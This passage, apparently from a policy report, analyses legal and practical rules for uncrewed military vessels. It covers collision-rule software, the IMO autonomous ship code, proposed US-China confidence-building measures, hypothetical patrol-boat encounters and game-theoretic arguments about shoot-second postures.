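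The memorandum that the two defence ministries signed in 2014 might have helped. According to Shugart, it says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. But if its definitions exclude uncrewed craft, China did not break it. The affair ended within a week, perhaps because the glider was cheap and unclassified and, unlike the EP-3 in 2001, had no crew to detain. An uncrewed submarine full of secret equipment would probably be harder to get back.

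### Duties that assume somebody is aboard

Even where existing rules cover an uncrewed craft, its owner may be unable to comply in the usual way. The COLREGs require every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" in order to make a full appraisal of the situation. Cameras and microphones can supply the sight and hearing, but it is less clear whether software can make the appraisal or whether a person ashore must make it from video that may be delayed or missing.

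The rules are also written for ships commanded by a merchant master or a naval captain. When a navy complained under INCSEA, the other navy had a captain it could restrain. If an autonomous boat behaves recklessly, the fault may lie with the officer who launched it, the operator who was supervising it and several other boats, or the company that wrote the code. Blame would be harder to assign, but the remedy might be more effective, since a navy can correct the software on every boat at once.

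Radio is a more immediate problem. An uncrewed boat can answer a call in CUES's standard phrases only if its software can do so or if it relays the call to an operator. Shugart points out that uncrewed craft may not carry equipment for the usual frequencies. Silence from an uncrewed boat would also be much harder to interpret than silence from a crewed warship. If a frigate calls three times and gets no answer, the boat may have no suitable radio, its link may have failed, or its operator may have orders not to reply.

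Existing rules also leave gaps in the protection of uncrewed craft. The 2014 memorandum advises commanders not to shine lights at a vessel's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but according to Shugart it does not address blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Dazzling a navigation camera can cause the same collision as dazzling a helmsman. The 1989 agreement covers more, since its rules on lasers and on interference with command networks protect equipment as well as people. But its laser rule may not cover temporary dazzling, because a camera that recovers after a minute has arguably not been damaged, even if the boat was blind in a busy strait for that minute.

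### The code for autonomous merchant ships

Merchant shipping has the same problems, and its regulators have made more progress. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global code for ships that steer themselves or are controlled from shore. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* took effect on 1 July as a voluntary standard for cargo ships. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), although the IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The code does not cover warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships on non-commercial government service.

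The IMO's timetable for its autonomous ship code has slipped. The CNAS report of March 2024 expected the voluntary code in 2025 and a mandatory one in force in 2028. MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* later reported that an IMO committee had moved the voluntary code's adoption to May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) now forecasts that states will adopt the mandatory code by July 2030 and that it will enter into force in January 2032.

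Even that schedule may be optimistic. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called the dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group agreed that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. It ran out of time to plan the trial period, in which governments will report how the voluntary code works in practice, so the committee will take that up in December 2026.

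The IMO code requires one master to be responsible for the ship at any given time. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Remote operators may keep the watch, and they must be able to override the navigation software immediately. If a ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, perhaps because its communications link has failed, it must enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined in advance.

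Naval lawyers could use the code's acceptance of remote masters as an analogy. If a master can command a 20,000-tonne freighter from an office, it is easier to argue that a naval officer can command a patrol boat from one. But the code has to conform to the law of the sea, so it cannot change the 1982 convention's definition of "warship", and it does not make remote operators a crew.

The code also has unresolved problems. Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code contradicts itself by defining "autonomous" as working without human intervention while requiring human oversight. She analysed a late draft, but both provisions are in the adopted text. It is also unsettled how a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, can supervise a control centre in another country. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working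 Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* leaves that question until such cases arise.

A foreign ship loses its right of innocent passage if it collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security. Friedman suggests that an autonomous ship's systems might gather such information unintentionally, a problem that matters more for navies than for freight companies. An autonomous vessel has to record its surroundings to steer, so a coastal state would have a ready argument for expelling a rival's uncrewed vessel.

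### Turning collision rules into software

Navies cannot wait until 2032, because their uncrewed vessels already share the sea with other traffic and are subject to the COLREGs. Programmers therefore have to translate rules written for officers into calculations.

Suppose an uncrewed boat is heading north at 12 knots, and its radar shows a freighter 4 nautical miles to the north and 4 to the east, heading west at 12 knots. Each is 4 miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will both arrive there in 20 minutes. Software can find this by calculating the time until the two vessels are closest, *t*, and the distance between them at that moment, *d*. If **r** is the freighter's position relative to the boat and **v** is its velocity relative to the boat, then:

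*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  *d* = |**r** + **v***t*|

Here **r** is (4, 4) miles, with east first and north second, and **v** is (−12, −12) knots. So *t* is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes, and *d* is zero. If the designers chose a safety margin of 1 mile, the software registers a risk of collision.

The boat then has to identify the type of encounter. The freighter is 45 degrees off the boat's starboard bow and crossing its path. Under Rule 15 of the COLREGs, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The boat must therefore give way, and the freighter should hold its course and speed.

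Finally, the software tests possible manoeuvres with the same formula. If the boat turns 20 degrees to starboard at once and keeps its speed, it will miss the freighter by 0.98 miles, slightly less than the margin. A 30-degree turn to starboard gives 1.46 miles and takes the boat behind the freighter. Turning 30 degrees to port also gives 1.46 miles, but it takes the boat across the freighter's bow, so the software rejects it. The boat turns 30 degrees to starboard, sounds one short blast to announce the turn, and resumes its course when the freighter is well past.

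In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff expressed several collision rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. They then trained a simulated ship by trial and error, letting it choose only manoeuvres that a separate program had checked against those rules. The ship always complied in critical encounters. But that guarantee covers only the rules as the researchers formalised them, and some of the COLREGs' most important phrases are very hard to formalise.

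The regulations require action "in ample time" and "with due regard to the observance of good seamanship". They also hold a vessel responsible for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires, and allow it to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A programmer has to replace "ample time" with a number of minutes, and a number that suits the open Pacific will be wrong in the Singapore Strait. The IMO code, under which changes of course or speed should be "timely", does not give a number either.

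Some military rules are easier for software to follow. Under INCSEA, as summarised in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), ships are to avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic where there are recognised traffic separation schemes. These schemes are marked lanes, so software can check an uncrewed boat's position against a chart. The boat's duty to remain "well clear" of another ship is harder to check because no charted boundary defines it.

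Good seamanship also involves predicting what other people will do. If the freighter had been on the boat's port side, the boat would have had to hold its course and speed and wait for the freighter to turn. The boat may act once it becomes apparent that the freighter is not giving way, and must act when the freighter can no longer prevent a collision alone. An experienced officer might notice that the freighter has been wandering off course for ten minutes, conclude that nobody is awake on its bridge, and act early. Crowded waters are harder because the crossing rules are written for two vessels at a time, and a boat may have to hold its course for one vessel while turning away from another.

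The CNAS report describes human error as the most common cause of collisions at sea and suggests that autonomous navigation could reduce it. That seems plausible for ordinary traffic, since software does not get tired and most freighters are trying to avoid collisions.

A rival warship could exploit the give-way rule by repeatedly approaching an uncrewed boat from starboard, so that the boat has to give way each time and is gradually pushed off its route. An officer aboard would soon realise that this was harassment, whereas software that handles each approach as a new crossing would keep turning. CNAS notes that a navy may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how it responds, and a few such approaches could show the rival captain at what distance the boat turns and by how much.

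## What would a code for autonomous encounters contain?

The quickest way to close these gaps is to amend existing agreements to cover uncrewed craft, and some proposals do little more than that. Others address problems that crewed ships seldom have, such as a patrol boat that stops responding to commands.

### The proposals

The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre outlined in 2021 is an early proposal and leaves most of the details open. It would set rules to make autonomous systems more predictable and have the two militaries share information in advance about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other, possibly over a hotline. They also suggest closing some areas to autonomous systems and marking the systems to show how autonomous they are.

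Horowitz and Scharre's other precedent, besides INCSEA, is maritime prize law, which governed how warships and privateers (private ships licensed to raid enemy trade) treated other vessels in wartime. Captains months from home relied on it to know which ships they could attack, how to mark their own, and what they owed a captured crew. Horowitz and Scharre want the new rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state that breaks one harms itself. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

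Kahn (2023) takes up the same idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* but gives more weight to what happens after an accident. She wants states to have a procedure ready for establishing responsibility and for giving both governments a way out of a confrontation. She thought the time was right because armed forces were starting to use AI but had not yet decided which systems they would end up with. The claim that they were still undecided is weaker now that the US Air Force has ordered uncrewed jets into production.

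Few people had worked on the subject when CNAS began studying whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop from the project, which the charity had supported with a $100,000 grant. One participant believed that the people in the room had spent more hours on CBMs for autonomous systems that day than anyone ever had before.

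The most specific proposals are Shugart's, for the United States and China. Shugart describes three packages, which the 2024 CNAS report recommends as successive steps:

- **A declaration.** The United States, preferably with allies such as Japan and Australia, announces that it will apply CUES to its uncrewed craft. It also applies the US-China understandings of 2014 and 2015 to them.
- **Small amendments.** Washington and Beijing write uncrewed craft into the same texts. Until the international collision rules catch up, both promise to follow existing guidance as far as they can.
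- **New measures.** The two governments negotiate rules that the present texts lack, on matters such as radio frequencies, jamming and craft that are out of control. They also agree to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft.

Shugart told Breaking Defense (*Avoiding accidental armageddon*) that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" by making a declaration, because it would probably program its craft to behave as declared anyway. If so, the declaration would mainly serve to tell Beijing what to expect. He concedes that China might become more suspicious of rules that the United States had written first.

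Either side could suspend the first two packages, and under the third it could exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needed. These opt-outs make the rules easier to sign but much weaker. Still, a navy that declares an exemption warns the other that its craft may start to behave differently.

Shugart wrote for two powers, but a growing number of states are developing uncrewed vessels for military use, according to *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott have proposed a regional framework modelled on Southeast Asian guidelines for military encounters. Such a framework could give smaller navies a say in rules that Washington and Beijing would otherwise set for them.

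The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft from two years of discreet talks among Chinese, American and other experts, including former officials with backgrounds in intelligence, diplomacy and weapons design. The centre, a conflict mediator, wanted them to set aside their governments' public positions and see what limits they could agree on before AI-enabled weapons became too common to restrict. The draft therefore covers more than encounters at sea. The talks are encouraging for anyone who wants a narrower code, though experts can agree on a text far more easily than their governments can.

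The two CNAS papers overlap less than one might expect:

| Provision | Horowitz and Scharre | Shugart |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Rules of the road, with details left open | Existing US-China and CUES rules, extended to uncrewed craft |
| Radio | Broadcasts showing a system's autonomy, as one option | Working frequencies for contact with crewed craft |
| Interference | Not covered | No blinding of navigation sensors or disruption of control links |
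| Boarding and salvage | Not covered | Only with the owner's consent, by extending the 2014 memorandum |
| Notice | Information about deployments in disputed areas | Further exchange of information |
| Loss of control | Not covered | A warning that a craft has "gone rogue" |
| Hotline | A real-time line for incidents | Existing military links, which are little used |
| Closed areas | Closed to autonomous systems | Open only to unarmed craft |

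### Two patrol boats with no code

Suppose two states claim the same reef and each has sent an uncrewed patrol boat. The boats are 4 nautical miles apart and heading straight towards each other, one eastbound and one westbound, each at 15 knots. The shallows around the reef begin a mile north of their track. The eastbound boat belongs to the state that holds the reef and is programmed to stay between the reef and any foreign government vessel. The westbound boat is only passing through.

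When two vessels meet head-on, the COLREGs require both to turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. The westbound boat turns 20 degrees to starboard, which takes it north, towards the reef. The eastbound boat's software registers a foreign vessel turning towards the reef and turns 20 degrees to port, which is also north, to stay in between. Both boats are now moving north at the same rate, so neither gets out of the other's way. If *s* is the distance between them, *u* the speed of each and *θ* the angle of the turn, they will collide after a time

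*t* = *s* / (2*u* cos *θ*)

which here is about eight and a half minutes. A sharper turn by the westbound boat won't help, because the eastbound boat will match it, and beyond about 27 degrees both would reach the shallows before they met. The westbound boat could stop. But its designers remember how China picked up an American glider in 2016, and they have programmed it never to stop near a foreign vessel.

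An officer ashore is watching the westbound boat on a screen. She calls the eastbound boat, which has no receiver for her frequency, and then starts to steer her own boat by hand. Ten miles away, a frigate captain from the other navy sees a foreign boat heading for the reef and jams its control link. The officer's screen goes blank, and the software continues as before.

After the collision, the frigate's crew lift the damaged westbound boat out of the water, saying it is a danger to shipping. Its owners want it back. They also want to know whether anyone ordered the other boat to turn into its path, but they have no agreed way to ask.

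### Steering, radio and jamming

A rule on manoeuvre would have to put avoiding a collision ahead of the boat's mission. If both boats had turned 20 degrees to starboard, they would have passed 1.4 miles apart, but the guard boat would have left its position between the reef and the other boat. A rival could exploit this rule by sending boats towards the reef just to make the guard boat move aside.

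Horowitz and Scharre compare such a rule to driving on the right, which nearly everyone obeys because the alternative is a crash. The comparison is less reassuring when nobody is aboard. Suppose that a government gains *g* if its boat holds course and the other gives way, loses *c* if neither gives way, and neither gains nor loses if its own boat turns aside. If it thinks the other boat will give way with probability *p*, holding course pays when

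*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

For a frigate with 200 sailors, *c* might be a hundred times *g*, so the captain would have to be 99% sure that the other ship would turn. For a cheap uncrewed boat, *c* might be no greater than *g*, so anything better than even odds would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, but a collision rule is probably less self-enforcing when craft are cheaper. Navies would then have to add a penalty, such as a formal complaint and an awkward annual meeting.

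The rule would probably also need to specify distances, because a programmer cannot leave "well clear" to a captain's judgement. If one navy chooses 500 metres and the other 2 miles, the first navy's boats will keep crowding the second's while staying within their own programmed limit. A code would need different distances for different waters, and navies would be tempted to send boats right up to each limit.

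The proposal is vaguest for aircraft. The 2024 CNAS report recommends that uncrewed aircraft "operate in a manner that minimizes hazards to other aircraft", which is hardly more precise than INCSEA's "greatest caution and prudence". Military aircraft have no counterpart to the COLREGs to supply the missing detail, and they usually have less time than ships to resolve a misunderstanding.

With a shared radio frequency, the officer ashore could have explained her boat's turn or asked the other boat to turn the opposite way. The equipment is cheap, but any transmission reveals a boat's position, and navies value some uncrewed craft because they are hard to find. Shugart asks for working frequencies only "as feasible". A vehicle deep under water cannot receive ordinary radio and would need sound signals or a schedule for surfacing.

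Craft designed for war may also have to operate without communicating. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons that can finish a mission where communication is impossible. Such a weapon could still carry a radio in peacetime, but once its owner has tested it without communications, other navies cannot assume that an unresponsive boat is broken.

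Even if a boat answers, its reply may not help much. Software can transmit a set phrase such as "I am altering my course to starboard", but a captain may want to ask why the boat has been circling his ship for an hour. Somebody could also imitate the boat on an open channel, so a navy might hesitate to trust a reassuring message when it most needs one.

The ban on interference would protect navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, as well as control and communication systems. In the reef encounter, jamming cut off the only person who was trying to prevent the collision. A captain has a selfish reason not to jam the control link of a rival's boat when it is close to his own ships, since a boat that has lost its operator may be harder to predict.

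A ban on jamming would remove one of the few ways to stop an uncrewed craft without destroying it. A captain who is forbidden to jam a drone that keeps flying over his deck has to tolerate it, get in its way or shoot it down, and he might shoot it down because nobody is aboard. A ban therefore needs an exception for craft that come dangerously close, and the two sides would certainly disagree about when the exception applied.

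The wording also leaves a gap because it protects the sensors a craft uses to navigate but doesn't cover those it uses to spy. The same camera often does both, so a navy could dazzle the camera and claim to have been protecting its own secrets.

### Notice, breakdown and recovery

INCSEA required notice of dangerous activities. Horowitz and Scharre extend the idea to autonomous systems in disputed areas, where the other side could ask beforehand how a system would behave. If the navy holding the reef had said its boat would stay between the reef and foreign vessels, the westbound boat's owners could have pointed out the conflict with the collision rules before either boat sailed.

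Such a notice also helps anyone who wants to evade the boat. A navy might reveal only the area, the dates and the type of craft, but a notice that covers the whole South China Sea for a year is useless. A state may also appear to be asking permission if it tells a rival about a patrol in waters it regards as its own. Diplomats could address this by adding a sentence saying that no notice affects either side's claims.

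Some governments may not want to give notice at all. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) expects states to make more use of uncrewed vessels in the "grey zone", the range of hostile activity short of war, because gaps in maritime law let them do so with few legal consequences. She adds that a state may misjudge how strongly its opponent will respond. Her paper deliberately recommends no rules, but if she is right, the states whose vessels cause the most trouble would have the most to lose from announcing them.

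The warning that a craft has "gone rogue" is meant to keep a malfunction from looking like an attack. The warning may matter more as navies hurry new craft into service. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is more willing than the United States to deploy imperfect systems, and could take the lead in fielding new undersea craft partly for that reason.

It's hard to tell when a boat is out of control, though. The COLREGs require a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly to show two red lights at night, but a boat with a software fault may steer perfectly well in the wrong direction. Loss of contact is a poor test too, because an autonomous boat may be out of contact by design. The notice of deployment could provide a better test. If a navy has announced where a boat will operate and until when, a boat found outside that area or after that date has either malfunctioned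 or broken the rules, and its owner should have to say which.

Owners will be reluctant to send this warning because it is embarrassing and shows a rival that a valuable boat is easy to seize. If the link has failed, they may also learn of the problem after everyone else, so the boat should be able to transmit the warning itself. A dishonest government could order an attack and then report a fault, but other navies would probably find the report more believable if it came before the damage.

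A boat that can stop itself is more useful than one that can only report a fault. The United States, Japan and several other states submitted a working paper to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons with draft articles that include limits on how long and how far a weapon may operate, possibly enforced by having it destroy or deactivate itself (CCW GGE, 2023). For a patrol boat, shutting down would usually be better than blowing up near another state's frigate, but it leaves the boat adrift.

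The warning therefore depends on the rule against boarding or salvage without consent, which would have barred the frigate's crew from taking the damaged boat. The rule fits the American view of these craft. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* reports that, under the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook, an uncrewed system can "operate independently as a ship" in at least some circumstances.

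An absolute ban on moving another state's craft would be unreasonable, however. A disabled boat in a shipping lane is dangerous at night, and a coastal state can't leave it there for a month while its owner arranges a tug. The code could allow the finder to tow the boat clear, provided that the finder reports it at once and does not open it. A navy could easily stretch such an exception. China, for example, said it took the glider to protect passing ships. Requiring the finder to return the craft within a few days would make that excuse less useful, though the finder would still have time to copy its hard drive.

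A hotline would let the two navies ask each other these questions. Horowitz and Scharre note that officers speaking privately are under less pressure to look strong than ministers making statements. The officer who answers may not know why a boat turned, and engineers may need days to read its logs, but the officer can probably find out within minutes whether anyone ordered the turn.

The hotline costs very little, and the main danger is that nobody answers. Shugart thinks Chinese officials treat military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. He adds that they raise the perceived risk of operating near China to discourage American patrols. If that is their strategy, a dependable hotline would undermine it, because American commanders would worry less about accidents.

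### Why the riskiest waters are the hardest to close

Closing an area could be the most effective of these provisions because it prevents encounters there. Horowitz and Scharre suggest candidates such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, waters with overlapping claims, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. Shugart's version would bar weapons but not vessels, so each side could still watch the area with unarmed craft.

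States would give up little by keeping autonomous aircraft away from an airliner route, because nobody's sovereignty depends on flying there. It would be harder to keep autonomous boats away from a disputed reef, where rival boats meet because both governments patrol to show that they take their claims to the water seriously. Withdrawing would look like a concession, whatever the agreement said. A state that claimed only a right of passage would have the same difficulty, since it would be agreeing not to use that right.

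A closure also affects the two sides unequally. If it covers only autonomous systems, the state with more crewed coastguard ships nearby, or a garrison on the reef, keeps its presence while the other loses some of its presence. A distant power may want uncrewed craft because it cannot keep enough crewed ships in the area.

The Taiwan Strait combines all these problems. Washington and Beijing disagree about its status, and both have military reasons to want uncrewed craft in it. Horowitz told the commission that Chinese underwater vehicles could be a growing challenge to the US Navy in narrow waters such as the strait. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, who wants to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain a month for the rest of his forces. A peacetime closure wouldn't forbid this wartime plan, but it would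 stop his forces from practising in the strait or putting craft there beforehand.

Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect closures to work best where the states already agree that an area is in dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart. Shugart suggests defining types of area in advance without naming places, which would spare each government a public concession over a particular reef. Either military, or both together, could then announce an unarmed-only area when tensions rose. But the two militaries would have to rely on each other's word about which boats were unarmed just when they trusted each other least.

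A more modest option is to borrow the "Special Caution Area" from the 1989 US-Soviet agreement. Both sides would keep their boats in the area but accept stricter rules, such as lower speeds and a larger passing distance. Neither would have to leave, so neither would appear to have given up its claim. Rival governments are much more likely to agree to a caution area than to a closure, though it would prevent fewer encounters.

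### The same boats under a code

Suppose the two states around the reef have adopted these provisions. A week before the encounter, each navy tells the other which waters its boat will patrol, on which dates and on what frequency, and adds that the notice does not affect its claim. The westbound boat's owners object to the guard boat's instructions, and the guard boat's programmers change them so that collision rules come first.

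At 4 miles, both boats turn 20 degrees to starboard and transmit a message saying so. The officer ashore hears the message and does not intervene. The frigate's captain sees the westbound boat turn towards the reef, but he knows the code requires the turn, so he does not jam the link. The boats pass 1.4 miles apart about seven and a half minutes later.

Suppose that, despite these rules, a fault keeps the westbound boat heading north after it has passed the guard boat and takes it out of the area its owners had announced. The boat transmits that it is out of control and shuts down its engine. The officer confirms this over the hotline, and the frigate stands by without boarding until a tug arrives the next day. The frigate's captain has to take some of this on trust, but he can see the boat drifting, which is consistent with its warning and the officer's explanation.

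This has drawbacks for the state that holds the reef. Even if nothing breaks down, its guard boat turns away and a foreign vessel comes within about a third of a mile of the shallows. Newspapers at home may well call that a retreat. If the westbound boat had really been heading for the reef, the guard boat would have moved out of its way.

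## When should an autonomous system be allowed to fire?

The two patrol boats at the reef only had to avoid each other. If they had carried guns, their programmers would also have had to decide when a boat may shoot. Navies guide their officers on this through rules of engagement, a state's orders on when and how its military may use force.

Marcin Marcinko, a Polish specialist in international law, explains in the materials of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) that these orders are meant to give senior commanders more control over an operation and to tell soldiers what they may do. Commanders adapt them to each operation and can make them stricter than the law of armed conflict for political reasons. For example, a government that wants to keep a war small might forbid its ships to attack some lawful targets.

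In peacetime, the rules mostly concern self-defence. Officers distinguish a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, from hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. A shell that lands beside a ship is a hostile act. A missile crew can show hostile intent by locking its targeting radar onto an aircraft, and the pilot may have only seconds to respond. The lawyer Nathan Leys writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) that the pilot may then fire first, because the law can treat the attack as already under way.

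Software can easily detect a radar lock, but programming it to interpret the lock is harder. A captain may ignore a lock from a particular frigate because he knows it locks onto everyone who passes. Marcinko points out that rules of engagement sound categorical, but soldiers often have to decide how to react using experience and even intuition. He therefore asks, without answering, whether fully autonomous weapons would need separate rules from the troops beside them.

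The Belfer Center report on Taiwan expects two layers of rules: a foundation of law and Pentagon policy built into the AI model, and operational rules that commanders add for a particular area. A ban on firing first could go in either layer. Commanders could quickly lift a ban in the operational layer when war came, but rivals would have less reason to rely on it. Putting the ban in the foundation would make it a firmer promise, but the navy might not be able to lift it in a war.

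### May a boat with no crew defend itself?

The case for letting a machine fire is strong when a missile is heading for a crewed ship, because sailors may die if the machine waits for them to decide. The Belfer Center notes that the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot air-defence system can already identify and engage threats on their own. The case is weaker for an uncrewed boat, which has only itself to protect.

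The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack if the need for self-defence is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out this test in 1842, after British forces had destroyed an American steamer, the Caroline. The force must also be necessary and proportionate.

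Suppose a shore battery is about to fire at an uncrewed boat, and the boat can survive only by hitting the battery and its crew. Leys argues that proportionality may require the boat to hold its fire, since it would be killing people to save equipment. He admits that experts may disagree. The Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepts that an attack on property alone may count as an armed attack. A practical objection is that if a state could never use force to protect uncrewed craft, a rival could sink them one after another. Leys's argument doesn't apply to a boat that only shoots down the incoming missile, since this endangers nobody.

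Heather Roff, whose work Leys discusses, goes further and argues that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons can never meet the proportionality requirement, because machines do not die and so the state has less reason to stop fighting. Leys replies that the legal test compares the force and damage on each side, not everything that might follow. He seems right about the law, but Roff's worry about long wars does not depend on the legal test.

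The law is also unclear on what a frigate may do if an uncrewed boat attacks it without orders. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack, but that supplying weapons to such bands is not. Leys reasons that if an autonomous boat counts as a weapon, its victim may have no right of self-defence. This seems strained, because the court was discussing weapons given to somebody else's fighters, whereas a navy's patrol boat remains in that navy's service. In 2003 the court left open whether mining a single warship could trigger the right of self-defence.

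Leys suggests a more useful solution. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held that small border clashes between infantry units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died. If governments treated small attacks that nobody ordered in the same way, the state that owns the boat would still be responsible, but the other state could not cite the attack as grounds for war.

### The shoot-second posture

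In the 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre propose a simpler rule, a "shoot-second" posture in which an autonomous system fires only after it has been fired on. They think this posture could be stable if every state adopted it. A state could also announce the policy on its own: "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively."

A threat to return fire is more credible when a machine will carry it out, because a rival might hope that a young officer would hesitate but can't expect that of software that works as announced. Horowitz and Scharre warn that larger threats would not be credible, such as a claim that an automatic system will start a war that no leader can stop. A promise that one boat will return fire is easier to believe because the state would risk much less by keeping it.

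However, the declaration does not define "fire at", so it is unclear whether the term covers water cannon or warning shots across a ship's bow, both of which coastguards use. If an uncrewed boat responds to a warning shot by hitting the ship that fired it, the boat has arguably followed the rule, but its owner may have started a battle.

The Soviet submarine B-59 came close to a similar mistake on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Its crew had been out of contact with their commanders for two days and believed that the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and according to Leys, its officers already had authority to use them. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, judged that this was not an attack and refused to consent to a launch, which required his agreement.

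A shoot-second rule would not have protected the American ships. The explosions around B-59 were real, so a machine following the rule could have concluded that the Americans had fired first. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that states already let captains decide when to fire in self-defence, but think leaving this decision to software is riskier. Arkhipov had to infer his opponents' intentions from a few explosions, and nobody has shown that a machine can do this reliably in a crisis.

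A code should define an attack narrowly, for example as the use of a weapon that has hit an autonomous boat or will hit it unless stopped. Jamming and warning shots would not qualify. A narrow definition would also limit what the boat may do in reply, since returning fire at one launcher is different from attacking every foreign ship nearby.

### When does holding fire pay?

Ideally such a rule would be self-enforcing. Horowitz and Scharre give two examples, the ban on refusing quarter to soldiers who surrender and the ban on perfidy. Perfidy means abusing a protection under the laws of war, for instance by raising a white flag to draw enemy soldiers into the open and then shooting them. An army that does this can expect the enemy to ignore its white flags when its own soldiers really want to surrender.

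Autonomous boats could commit something close to perfidy. If a boat transmitted that it was out of control and then fired on a frigate coming to help, other captains might sink the next boat that sent the same message, even if the message was true. The navy that cheated would lose a warning it might need. But the ban on refusing quarter has no obvious equivalent between machines, because a boat cannot surrender or be afraid.

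Whether holding fire is self-enforcing depends on what each side gains by shooting first. Suppose two armed boats meet, and each navy has programmed its boat either to hold fire or to fire first. In this table the numbers are invented, a higher number is better, and navy A's result comes first:

| | B holds fire | B fires first |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fires first** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

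If A thinks B will hold fire with probability *p*, holding fire is worth 4*p* to A on average. Firing first is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding fire is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* is above 50%. Two navies that trust each other this much will both hold fire, and neither can gain by changing its program alone. If they trust each other less, both fire and each gets 1. A public declaration can help by raising *p*.

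If a successful first shot is worth 5 instead of 3, firing first is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from holding fire. Each navy therefore does better by firing first whatever the other does, and a declaration alone cannot change this. Both would be better off if both held fire, which gives them 4 each, than if both fired, which gives them 1 each.

Between these two cases, the trust required rises quickly. If a successful first shot is worth *f*, holding fire is better when

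*p* > 1 / (5 − *f*)

for any *f* below 4. At 3.5, A must think B is more than 67% likely to hold, and at 3.8 more than 83%. Because missile warfare at sea favours whoever strikes first, *f* could be high in the waters where navies most need the rule.

The declaration works better if the boat is likely to survive the first shot. Suppose *f* is 5, but a boat that is fired on survives and fires back with probability *q*, in which case both navies get 1. Shooting first at a boat that would have held fire is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, which is less than 4 if *q* is greater than a quarter. A small patrol boat may not have even that chance against a missile, but a group of boats that can lose one and keep fighting probably does.

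Restraint is also easier when boats are cheap and carry no crew, although cheap boats made the collision rule harder to enforce. The 0 in the table could stand for a sunk ship and dead sailors. If a navy considers losing an uncrewed boat no worse than an exchange of fire, the 0 becomes a 1. If a first shot is again worth 3, holding fire is then better whenever there is any chance that the other side will hold.

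### How submarines broke prize law

Maritime prize law shows what can happen when the incentives to follow the rules change. It began in the 12th century, and European states developed it between the 15th and the 19th. A captain who stopped an enemy merchant ship could seize the ship and its cargo, but he had to provide for the safety of the people aboard. A warship usually risked little by doing so, since few merchant ships could fight it. He also had a financial reason to follow the rules, because a prize court at home had to approve the capture before he could profit from it.

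Obeying these rules was dangerous for a submarine. It had to surface to stop a ship, and on the surface even a small gun could sink it. It also had little room for another ship's crew and few sailors to spare for taking a prize into port. During the First World War, Britain armed merchant ships and sent out decoys with hidden guns, which waited for a German submarine to surface before opening fire.

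In February 1917 Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the incentives to break the rules were too strong and the rules had failed to adapt. In 1936, governments restated the rule that submarines must put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, but the rule failed again in the Second World War.

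A shoot-second rule could fail as prize law did if it required an uncrewed submarine to reveal itself or wait for a hit, because the submarine survives mainly by hiding and one torpedo would destroy it. A surface boat that is already visible loses much less by holding fire. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk for a peacetime code, however, because prize law broke down when Germany was trying to cut off Britain's supplies, and navies at peace have far less to gain from sinking each other's boats.

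### Mistaken shots

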